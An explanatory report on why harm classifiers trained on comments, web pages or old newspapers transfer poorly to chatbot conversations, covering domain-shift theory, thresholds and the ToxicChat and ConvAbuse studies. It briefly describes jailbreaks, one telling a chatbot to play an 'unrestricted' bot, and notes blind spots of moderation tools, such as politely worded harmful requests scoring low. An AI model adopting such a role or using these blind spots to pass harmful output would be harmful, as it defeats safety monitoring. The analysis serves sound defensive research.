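# Transferring Harm Classifiers Trained on Historical or Web Text to Chatbot Conversations

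## Harm classifiers, their training text and chatbot conversations

A harm classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a label or score for some kind of harm, such as toxicity, hate or violence. Publishers and platforms began using these programs in the late 2010s, when comment sections had grown too busy for human moderators alone. The best known, Google's Perspective API, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). People now apply the same programs, and newer ones made in much the same way, to chatbot conversations. But many of these classifiers were trained on comment threads, web pages or even scanned nineteenth-century newspapers, and it is far from obvious that what they learned there carries over to chatbot conversations.

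### How a harm classifier is made

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the whole process of building a classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia. The researchers started with 63 million comments from talk pages, where editors argue about articles and with one another. This was too many to label by hand, so they selected about 116,000. Fewer than 1% of comments in a random sample were attacks, too few to learn from, so they took two thirds of their comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. About 17% of these comments were attacks.

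At least ten crowd workers then judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They often disagreed: Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Testing a classifier requires a gold label, the answer counted as correct for each text. Most researchers use the majority vote of the raters, as *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) does with these same Wikipedia comments, but this discards how much the raters disagreed. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), a study of abuse in chatbot logs, kept every individual rating because a majority vote can erase minority views of what counts as abuse. Individual ratings can also improve training. Wulczyn and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the fraction of raters who saw an attack (for example, seven in ten) predicted the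 majority label better than one trained on the majority label.

Training means adjusting the numbers inside a statistical model until its outputs come close to the human labels. The best Wikipedia model used short sequences of characters, which probably helps with misspelt insults. It received only the text of the comment, without the author's past behaviour or the surrounding discussion. More recent classifiers replace the character counts with a language model, but developers still collect text, label it and train the model on it.

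The trained model returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a text is flagged. A high threshold spares harmless texts and misses more harmful ones; a low threshold does the reverse. Suppose a classifier has gone through 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful by their gold labels:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
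| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 40/60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, 40/50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73. It is low whenever either is low. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, 20/950, or 0.02. Accuracy would be misleading here because a program that flagged nothing would classify 95% of these messages correctly.

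At the threshold that Wulczyn and colleagues chose, 0.425, the classifier's precision and recall were both 0.63 and its false-positive rate was 0.0034. Attacks are so rare that more than a third of its flags are wrong even at this low false-positive rate. Among 100,000 random comments, about 900 are attacks. The classifier flags about 570 of them, along with about 340 of the 99,100 harmless comments. Harm is also uncommon in chatbot traffic. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that users had made public, reports toxicity in 2.9% of user messages.

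### Three kinds of training text

The classic training text comes from forums, social media and news sites. Members of the public wrote it for one another, mostly in reply to an article or another commenter, and researchers labelled it to help moderators find what to remove. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million such comments, now called Civil Comments. Crowd raters judged 8% of them toxic. The researchers also wanted to check whether classifiers give harmless comments higher scores merely because they mention, for instance, gay or Muslim people.

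Journalists, companies, hobbyists and propagandists write general web pages for anyone who finds them. Developers label these pages to decide which ones a language model should learn from. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had an LLM labeler (a large language model used in place of human raters) sort three million pages into safe, topical and toxic. Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it, such as an article on suicide prevention. Toxic pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the web collections and topical ones 3.4% to 10.6%, so a filter based on subject matter alone would discard more useful pages than harmful ones.

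Digitised books and newspapers are another source of training text. Their authors, mostly of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, wrote for readers of their own day, and the scanning software that later turned the print into text introduced errors. Such text is free of copyright, which makes it attractive for training language models, but it carries the prejudices of its time. To filter it, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (*Toxicity of the Commons*, 2024) used an LLM to label two million passages and trained a classifier named Celadon on some of them.

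Nobody collected this text with chatbots in mind. In machine learning, the kind of text a classifier trains on is called its source domain, and the kind people later use it on is called its target domain.

### What changes in a conversation with a chatbot

Commenters mostly assert things. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *ToxicChat*, a test set of real messages to a chatbot, that chatbot users instead ask questions and give instructions. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) sorted 2,000 English messages to ChatGPT, half from 2023 and half from 2025, by what the user was using them to do. Requests and questions made up 97.7% of the 2023 messages and 98.4% of the 2025 messages, and the rest were greetings, thanks and the like. The users had all chosen to share these conversations publicly. Private conversations may differ, but hardly by enough that requests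 and questions would no longer be the majority.

If users mainly make requests and ask questions, the harm in a user turn (one message from the person) will often lie in what they want rather than how they phrase it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a ranking of races by IQ and includes "please" and "thanks". Only 10.9% of the requests and questions from 2025 contained any marker of politeness, so the typical harmful request is probably neutral in tone. A model that has learned to rely on hostile words has little basis for flagging such a request.

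Much of a message's meaning also depends on the surrounding conversation. In the 2025 sample, 58.3% of messages continued an earlier exchange, and 52% of requests for a task left the action unstated, as in "Do the same for the rest". Such a message can't be classified as harmful or harmless on its own. The same problem arises on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped messages into stretches of 50 lines because the same line can be innocent or part of grooming. In chatbot conversations, undesirable behaviour may also first appear after the opening turn, as it does in 229 real conversations in the benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (2026).

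A chatbot's messages have no real counterpart in a comment thread. They are usually fluent and even-tempered, more like a reference book than a forum post, and lack the slang and shouting that often accompany abuse online. *ShareChat* finds generally lower toxicity rates in chatbots' answers than in users' messages. The answers may well be less toxic, but harm in tidy prose may also get low scores. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

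Finally, "you" in a chatbot conversation often refers to the machine. In the logs of three older chatbots, Cercas Curry and colleagues found that 92% of the abuse targeted the system, whereas in a Twitter dataset only 46.85% of abusive posts targeted the person being addressed. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) found a different pattern with chatbots built on large language models. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, they audited 777,000 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a site where visitors compare models. They compared OpenAI's moderation tool, a general content classifier, with a list of phrases typical of hostility towards an assistant. In a sample of 223 user turns that the tool had marked as harassment or hate and the list had not, only 8.1% were hostile to the assistant. Most of the others asked it to produce something toxic. Among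 turns that both had flagged, the share hostile to the assistant was still only 35%. A content score can show that a message involves abuse, but not whether the user is abusing the assistant or asking it to write abuse.

Some invented messages illustrate the differences. A classifier trained on comments would have to learn something new to label each one correctly.

- "Please write a warm note from my aunt's bank asking her to confirm her PIN." This is a request for help with fraud, and every word in it is friendly. The classifier would have to learn to judge the thing requested and its effect on somebody outside the conversation.
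- "You are useless, that is the third wrong answer." In a comment thread this insults a reader. Here it insults software, and the correct label depends on whether the operator counts that as abuse. The classifier would need to take account of the addressee.
- "My son's classmate called him a fat pig. What should I write to the teacher?" The message is harmless, and the insult in it is a report. The classifier would have to tell an insult that someone passes on from one that someone makes.
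- "Good, now write ten more and vary the names." After a set of practice dialogues for a language class this is harmless; after a fake product review it is not. No amount of training on single messages would help, because the classifier needs the earlier turns as part of its input.
- "Certainly. To read your partner's messages unnoticed, begin by borrowing the phone overnight." This is an assistant turn, courteous and correctly punctuated, and it helps someone spy on a partner. The classifier would have to learn that instructions can do harm without any ill will in the wording.

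### Toxicity, hate speech and harmful requests

Transfer is difficult partly because these messages call for different labels. Borkan and colleagues define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. Hate speech is narrower in one way, since it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion, but it need not be rude. A pseudo-scientific essay can be hateful in civil language. A request is harmful because of what answering it could lead to, whatever its tone. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes its crime categories as responses that "enable, encourage, or provide instructions for" the crime.

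Researchers regularly use a classifier for one kind of harm to measure another. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, which scores toxicity, and found that researchers repeatedly used its scores to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models. They cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which the toxicity score, compared with human judgements of incivility, reached an F1 of at most 0.33 at any threshold. The toxicity label is also defined in two ways. Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to raters required only one of the two.

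Guard models are harm classifiers built to check the messages of a chatbot's users, the chatbot's answers, or both. They are often language models themselves, trained on prompts and responses with a list of forbidden categories. WildGuard, one of several that *ExpGuard* (2026) describes, separately classifies whether a prompt is malicious, whether a response is unsafe and whether the chatbot refused. Some guard models also take a written policy as input, so whoever writes the policy defines harm, as Hartmann and colleagues remark. Like older classifiers, guard models can depend too much on vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard relying too heavily on keywords will turn away harmless users whose questions resemble harmful ones.

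### Why the transfer matters

Classifiers trained on online comments are still used on chatbot conversations. *ShareChat* scored its conversations with OpenAI's tool and with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from public comment-labelling competitions. When such a classifier is used to block live messages, its errors are at least visible, because a user with a legitimate question gets a refusal or a dangerous request goes through.

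Classifier errors are harder to notice when developers use the classifier to prepare language models. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. A filter that wrongly flags African-American English, as Perspective tends to, removes text in that dialect before the model can learn from it. If developers then evaluate the model with the same classifier, the results will not reveal the loss.

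Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and the groups that built on it have to choose a replacement. They will need to know what any replacement's scores mean on text unlike its training text, and in particular whether a label learned from comments, web pages or old newspapers is still the right label when one party to the conversation is a chatbot.

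## What learning theory predicts when a classifier meets new text

Learning theorists have studied the general case of a classifier trained on one kind of data and used on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new user. The theory separates the possible causes of failure and shows which of them a developer can measure without labelling any chatbot messages, but it can't predict how well a given classifier will do on those messages.

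### The three shifts

Let x be a text and y its correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Let p and q be the probability distributions in the source and target domains. Domain shift means that the joint distribution of texts and labels differs between the two domains, p(x, y) ≠ q(x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) groups types of shift by which part of the joint distribution changes.

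Under covariate shift, q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). The mix of texts changes while any given text keeps its label. A classifier trained on comments under news articles may have had few examples of teenage slang, but a threat in that slang is a threat in both the training data and the new text. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) reports a case within Civil Comments, where the target domain was comments that mention women and the source was all other comments. A statistical test found that covariate shift had cut a toxicity classifier's accuracy by more than 5% in some subgroup of the target comments, but found no evidence that the labels had changed (p = 0.83). The comments in that subgroup were more often about politics, race and identity.

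Under prevalence shift, q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Harmful texts become rarer or more common, but the distribution of texts within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same. Wulczyn and colleagues produced something close to this shift by oversampling comments from blocked Wikipedia users.

Concept shift means that q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) because the standard for the label has changed. For example, "You are useless" may get a different label when it is said to a chatbot instead of a person. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of the n-word, whose toxicity even human raters find hard to judge without knowing who is speaking. Strict definitions of concept shift also require the mix of texts to stay the same, which hardly ever happens when a classifier moves from comments to chat.

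Authors use these names differently. "Label shift" means prevalence shift in Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, but concept shift in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022).

Prevalence shift can also change q(y | x), though only for texts whose label is ambiguous. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the same cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic. Similarly, "How long does this drug stay in the blood?" is more likely to be a harmful request on a service with many malicious users, even if the definition of harm is unchanged. Unlabelled text often isn't enough to tell which shift has occurred. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) warns that analysts cannot know in advance whether they face covariate or prevalence shift, and that the two assumptions tend to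 give markedly different estimates.

### A bound on the target error

The central result of Ben-David and colleagues limits how often a classifier h can be wrong in the target domain:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the source error, or the share of source texts that h labels wrongly. Developers routinely estimate it on held-out data.

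The second term measures how much source and target texts differ for a given type of classifier, such as linear classifiers. Any two classifiers of that type will give different labels to some proportion of the source texts and some proportion of the target texts. Half the divergence, ½ d(S, T), is the largest gap between these two proportions across all such pairs.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

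The proof starts from the fact that the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target texts. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on target texts at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on source texts. They can disagree on a source text only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ, the sum of the source and target errors of h*. With a source error of 5%, half a divergence of 20% and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 29%.

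Developers can estimate the divergence without harm labels by training a second classifier on texts from both domains to tell which domain each text came from. If it misclassifies 10% of the comments as chat and 10% of the chat messages as comments, the estimated divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, and half of that is 0.8. This method tends to underestimate the divergence in the theorem. Comments and chatbot requests are probably easy to tell apart, and the guarantee for a comment classifier on chat would then be nearly useless.

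The bound accounts for concept shift through λ. Suppose that 10% of the texts in each domain would count as harmful in a comment thread but harmless in a chat. A classifier that receives only the text must get each of these wrong in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 0.10 regardless of the size of the model or the amount of source data. λ can also be high without concept shift if the type of classifier is too simple to handle both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) therefore proves a related bound in which the last term is just the average difference between the two domains' correct labels, which is zero under pure covariate shift.

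λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled chat messages alone, however many there are. If two chatbot operators had identical unlabelled logs but opposite policies on insults to the chatbot, their values of λ would differ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating this term usually takes at least some labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

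They left λ out of their experiments, which classified product reviews as positive or negative. That was reasonable because words of praise mean much the same thing whether the product is a novel or a deep fryer. Language that signals harm in the training text may not signal harm in chat, so λ can't be safely ignored there.

### An upper bound does not predict failure

The bound gives the worst-case error on new text. When it is large, theory doesn't guarantee that transfer will work, but transfer may still succeed. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which texts are points on a line. The source texts lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are harmful. The target texts lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are harmful. The domains don't overlap, yet a classifier that flags everything between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both.

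But training on the source alone may not find that classifier. The source data fix the lower edge of the interval at −½ but allow the upper edge to be anywhere above 0. Every such choice fits the source perfectly, while the error on the target ranges from 0 to 50% depending on the choice. Where the upper edge falls depends on the training method and on luck. A developer can't tell a good outcome from a bad one using source data alone, and has to test on the target.

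In the review experiments, classifiers trained on product types more distant from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. Distance may therefore help in choosing between two source datasets, provided that their labels mean the same thing. It was useless for forecasting the error rate itself, because the distance term alone was well above ½ for books and for DVDs, and random guessing is wrong only half the time.

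### One classifier at three prevalences

Prevalence shift is the easiest of the three to work out by hand. Lipton and colleagues prove that under pure prevalence shift a fixed classifier keeps its recall and its false-positive rate, because each depends only on how the harmful texts or the harmless texts look. Precision does change. If π is the share of harmful texts,

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

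Take a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and give it 100,000 messages:

| Share harmful | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 7.1% | 5,680 | 4,645 | 55% | 0.65 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% | 0.14 |

The first row is a typical balanced test set, the second has the toxicity rate of ToxicChat, and the third might be a service that people use mostly for homework and code. The classifier is the same in all three. About one in 17 of its flags is wrong on the balanced set, but more than nine in ten are wrong when the toxicity rate is 0.5%.

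A threshold tuned for accuracy on the balanced set is therefore too low when harmful messages are rare. On the balanced set, lowering the threshold to catch another 1% of the harmful texts raises accuracy as long as it flags less than another 1% of the harmless ones. At a prevalence of 0.5%, there are 199 harmless messages for every harmful one, so the same change can produce up to 199 false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. For even half its flags to be correct at a recall of 80%, the classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.4%.

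Prevalence can change which of two models makes fewer errors. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as moderators on balanced sets. Gemma-2-9B flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. With half the items harmful, Gemma is wrong on 17% and OLMo on 32%. If both rates stayed the same but only 5% of items were harmful, Gemma would be wrong on 26% and OLMo on 12%. But a program that flagged nothing would be wrong on 5%, so counting all errors equally is a poor way to choose a moderator. Hu finds that models with few misses do better again when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm.

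### Which repair fits which shift

The standard fix for covariate shift is reweighting. Developers retrain the classifier on the source data, multiplying each text's weight by q(x)/p(x), its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. If questions make up 1% of the source comments and 20% of the target chat messages, each question in the training data counts 20 times. The existing labels remain valid, so developers don't need new ones. They do need to estimate the ratio, which Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, calls a potentially quite challenging problem in itself. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of messages that never occur in the source, such as requests for phishing emails when the comments contain none.

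Another popular approach trains the model to represent the two domains so similarly that a second classifier can't tell them apart. This lowers the divergence but can raise λ. In the example with points on a line, Zhao and colleagues align the two domains so that the harmful half of one overlaps the harmless half of the other. Any classifier using this representation then has error rates on the two domains that add up to 100%. They also prove that perfect alignment must cause errors whenever prevalence differs, because a classifier that can't distinguish the domains flags the same share of texts in both. If 50% of the texts in one domain and 7.1% in the other are harmful, its error rates on the two must add up to at least 42.9%.

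Recalibration corrects for prevalence shift. A score is calibrated if, among texts that score 0.9, 90% are harmful. A classifier calibrated on one mix of texts is no longer calibrated when the prevalence of harm changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, gives an example in which an influx of adversarial content raises the unsafe share to 35%, making the old probabilities too low. Moving from a balanced training set to chat makes them too high. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the correction, which uses Bayes' theorem to multiply the odds of harm by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A score of 0.9 on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 7.1% the corrected probability is 41%, and at 0.5% it is about 4%.

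The new prevalence is usually unknown, but Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled target text. If the classifier from the table flags 8% of all chat messages, then 0.08 = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π), so the estimated prevalence π is 4%. This assumes that only prevalence has changed. If no chat messages were harmful but the false-positive rate had risen from 5% to 8%, the classifier would also flag 8% of messages, and the estimate would still be 4%.

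Concept shift calls for new labels, because the correct label for the same text may have changed. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* points out that adding an indicator of the domain to the input can turn a conflict between labels into covariate shift. "You are useless", marked as addressed to a chatbot, is a different input from the same words marked as addressed to a person, so one model can learn both labels, though it still needs labelled examples of the chatbot version. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three, and regard cases where the texts and their labels change together as currently impossible to solve. They were writing about classification in general, but a move from comment threads to chatbots looks very much like such a case. A developer with enough labelled chatbot text can avoid the difficulty by training on it.

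### Thresholds and rankings

Resetting the threshold takes less work than any of this, and Scott proves that it is enough when ranking texts by their probability of harm gives the same order in the source as in the target. The developer then sets the threshold so that the classifier flags as many messages as the moderators can review, and no other classifier would catch more harm with that number of flags. The two kinds of text may otherwise be very different, as long as the source covers everything that occurs in the target. Pure prevalence shift meets the ranking condition, and so does a policy change that makes every text somewhat more acceptable without changing the order.

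Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks messages in the wrong order. Suppose that a comment classifier gives 0.03 to the friendly request about the aunt's PIN and 0.70 to the parent who quotes the insult "fat pig". Any threshold low enough to flag the fraud also flags the parent. Recalibration doesn't help either, because it changes the scores without reordering them. Hu recalibrated six language models this way, which cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left their misses and false alarms unchanged.

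Tuning a threshold also requires a usable range of scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before its verdict and gives scores of practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When the false-positive rate is capped at 1%, the model keeps only about a tenth of its recall.

The usual measure of ranking is ROC AUC, the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5, and AUC does not depend on the threshold or on how common harmful text is. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, moved classifiers between three hate-speech datasets of social media posts and found a mean AUC of 0.672 on the new dataset. The classifiers therefore ranked about a third of the pairs in the wrong order, even though the genre had not changed. The datasets also define hate differently, so the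 errors may come from both the texts and the meaning of the label. Retraining the classifiers on their own confident predictions lowered the mean AUC to 0.647, while training them further on 2,000 human labels from the new dataset raised it to 0.891.

Those 2,000 labels were more useful than they would be on chat traffic, because between 41% and 53% of the test posts in these datasets were hateful. If 0.5% of chat messages were harmful, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about ten harmful ones. Developers who label chat messages will have to seek out harmful ones, as Wulczyn and colleagues did on Wikipedia, and then correct the scores for the prevalence shift this creates.

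## Controlled tests of forum-trained classifiers on chatbot text

For years, researchers have tested hate-speech classifiers across datasets, mostly from different social media platforms. According to *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025), classifiers usually do poorly on platforms they weren't trained on because they rely on cues such as particular slurs or the names of minorities. Moving to another kind of text brings other errors. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) ran five toxicity detectors on 6,533 code reviews and 4,140 chat messages between software developers. The detectors made errors on "kill" and "dump", which are ordinary words in programming, and on comments in which people called their own work stupid. F1 fell further on the formal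 code reviews than on the chat, and retraining two of the detectors on developers' text improved them considerably. But *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that such tests usually lack a clear measure of how much the two datasets differ, so it is hard to say which kind of shift caused a drop.

ToxicChat has the same weakness, but it tests classifiers on real messages to a chatbot built on a large language model, and it includes an experiment that changes only the training text.

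### The messages and labels in ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues took their messages from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation and dropped anything shorter than three words or not in English, which left 10,166 messages. Four of the researchers labelled the messages, using a definition from earlier work on offensive language in social media. A message counted as toxic if at least three of the four agreed. Their agreement on a trial set of 720 messages was 96.11%, which is well above chance but less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each marked a random 7% of messages as toxic would agree on 87% of them.

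To reduce hand labelling, the researchers used Perspective to screen the messages first. They counted any message that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it, which removed 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages. In the trial set, this rule missed 1 of 48 toxic messages. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%, and the missed messages would tend to be the politely worded ones that comment classifiers are worst at detecting. The researchers later labelled another 2,756 messages by hand and used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had overlooked.

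In the finished dataset, 7.10% of messages are toxic. About a quarter of these, or 1.75% of all messages, are jailbreaks, which try to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. One typical jailbreak tells the chatbot to play an "unrestricted" bot with no ethical limits.

### Two opposite ways of failing

Lin and colleagues tested four existing tools on half of the messages. They used Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7 and the yes-or-no output of OpenAI's moderation tool.

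| Tool | Main training text | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Recall on jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Social media, plus OpenAI's own traffic | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| Perspective | Online comments | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| ToxDectRoberta | Tweets | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | Posts from banned Reddit communities | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |

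Perspective, ToxDectRoberta and OpenAI's tool were usually right when they flagged a message, but they missed most of the toxic ones. Perspective caught only about ten of the roughly 360 toxic messages in the test half, and its high precision is based on about eleven flags.

HateBERT failed by flagging almost everything. Its precision and recall imply about 4,400 flags among the 5,083 messages in the test half. A program that flagged every message would have had a precision of about 7%, slightly better than HateBERT's 6.3%. (Lin and colleagues write that they scored only messages that people had labelled, but a random half would contain only about 2,800 of those, so the HateBERT figures seem to cover the whole half.)

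HateBERT would block messages from nearly every user, so an operator would soon notice the problem and remove the filter. Perspective would block almost nothing, and the operator might conclude that users were behaving well.

The low recall is partly due to the threshold of 0.7. In the trial data used for the pre-filter, Perspective scored about 39% of messages above 0.04, including 47 of the 48 toxic ones. A threshold of 0.04 would give a recall of 98% on these messages, but only about one flag in six would be correct. The F1 would be about 28%, more than five times the figure at 0.7, although the researchers had picked the 0.04 threshold using these same 720 messages. They found that higher scores generally went with a higher chance of toxicity, but that no threshold separated toxic from harmless messages well. So Perspective's ranking of chat messages is informative, but not good enough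 for a filter.

Later figures for OpenAI's tool are much better. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists it at 61.4 on a later release of ToxicChat, compared with 82.2 for a model trained on ToxicChat. The tool, its threshold and the dataset's labels may all have changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from a better classifier.

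### The same model with different training text

The four tools differ in size, training method and threshold as well as training text. To isolate the effect of the text, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model, roberta-base, separately on each of six older datasets, cutting down the larger ones to make the sizes comparable. They also trained it on all six together and on the other half of ToxicChat, and repeated each run five times.

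| Training data | Kind of text | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Recall on jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HSTA | Tweets | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | Statements written by GPT-3 | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Sentences from web pages | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
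| ConvAbuse | Messages to older chatbots | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| All six combined | Mixed | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | Messages to Vicuna | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

The model trained on ToxicChat scored 20 points higher in F1 than the model trained on the best older dataset, with only about 360 toxic training examples. The most direct test of transfer from forums to chat was the model trained on Jigsaw comments, which missed four out of five toxic messages. Jailbreaks account for little of this poor recall. Excluding them from the count raises the Jigsaw model's recall only to about 24%, and lowers the ToxicChat model's to about 64%.

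The table's ranking roughly follows how close the training data is to chat, with film reviews and tweets at the bottom and ConvAbuse, the only older dataset of people talking to chatbots, at the top. This pattern probably means something, but ConvAbuse's F1 had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, and its lead over RealToxicityPrompts is only 4 points. The Jigsaw and ToxiGen models have nearly the same F1, but the Jigsaw model flagged a third as many messages as were actually toxic, while the ToxiGen model flagged three times as many. F1 at a single threshold depends on both how well a model ranks messages and how readily it flags them, and the latter depends partly on how common toxic examples were in the training data. An AUC for each model would have separated the two.

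Pooling the six datasets gave a lower F1 than either ConvAbuse or RealToxicityPrompts alone. Pooling is a common remedy for poor transfer because a model that learns from many platforms should depend less on the quirks of any one, but it works only if the datasets label the same thing. HSTA's labels mark hate, Jigsaw's mark toxic comments, and ConvAbuse's mark abuse that is mostly aimed at a machine. A model that doesn't receive the source of each text as input has to compromise between these standards. The pool also includes the film reviews and tweets, which were of little use on their own. Recall on jailbreaks fell to 5.1%, close to the Jigsaw model's figure, even though three of the other datasets had given between 32% and 80%. Lin and colleagues did not try leaving out one dataset at a time, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

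Adding the chatbot's answer to the user's message raised the classifier's F1 only from 72.1% to 72.6%, which is within the variation between runs. The answers do contain some information about toxicity. A refusal, for example, is a strong hint that the request was toxic, and a model trained only on Vicuna's answers predicted the toxicity of the users' messages with an F1 of 63.3%.

### Why comments worked better on ConvAbuse

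Two years before ToxicChat, Cercas Curry and colleagues ran a similar test on ConvAbuse, and classifiers trained on forum text did well. ConvAbuse contains 6,837 user messages to three systems: Alana v2, a social bot available through Amazon's Alexa; CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets to air travellers; and a version of ELIZA, an old chatbot that imitates a psychotherapist. Eight gender studies students labelled the messages. Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse and sexism 19%.

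The researchers trained BERT, another small language model, on different datasets and tested it on ConvAbuse. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless messages. A classifier that never flags anything would score about 45%.

| Classifier | Macro F1 on ConvAbuse (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on ConvAbuse | 88.9 |
| BERT trained on all the Wikipedia comments | 88.4 |
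| BERT trained on a small sample of them | 83.7 |
| Perspective | 74.0 |
| List of abusive keywords | 54.6 |
| BERT trained on tweets | 37.6 |

With similar amounts of data, classifiers trained on chatbot messages scored about five points higher than those trained on Wikipedia comments. Training on the full Wikipedia set, which is around 40 times as large, nearly eliminated this difference, and a simple linear classifier did better with it (87.2%) than with ConvAbuse (84.4%). Enough comments could make up for the difference in domain, even though the Wikipedia comments average 65 words and are full of terms like "article" and "edit", while the chatbot messages average between five and seven words.

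The main reason is probably that the kinds of harm differ. People who abused these bots mostly insulted or sexually harassed them in plain terms, and the raters judged only 16% of the abuse to be implicit. An insult to a bot uses much the same words as an insult to a Wikipedia editor. In ToxicChat, the harm often lies in what the user asks for, and Wikipedia comments contain few such requests. This suggests that the main obstacle to transfer is the shift from abusive wording to harmful requests, more than the presence of a chatbot.

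Two details of the experiments limit this comparison. Cercas Curry and colleagues picked many of their messages from conversations containing words on lists of profanities and hate terms, which makes explicit abuse more common and easier to detect. Lin and colleagues trained on a reduced set of Jigsaw comments, so their experiment didn't test whether 40 times as many would have helped there too.

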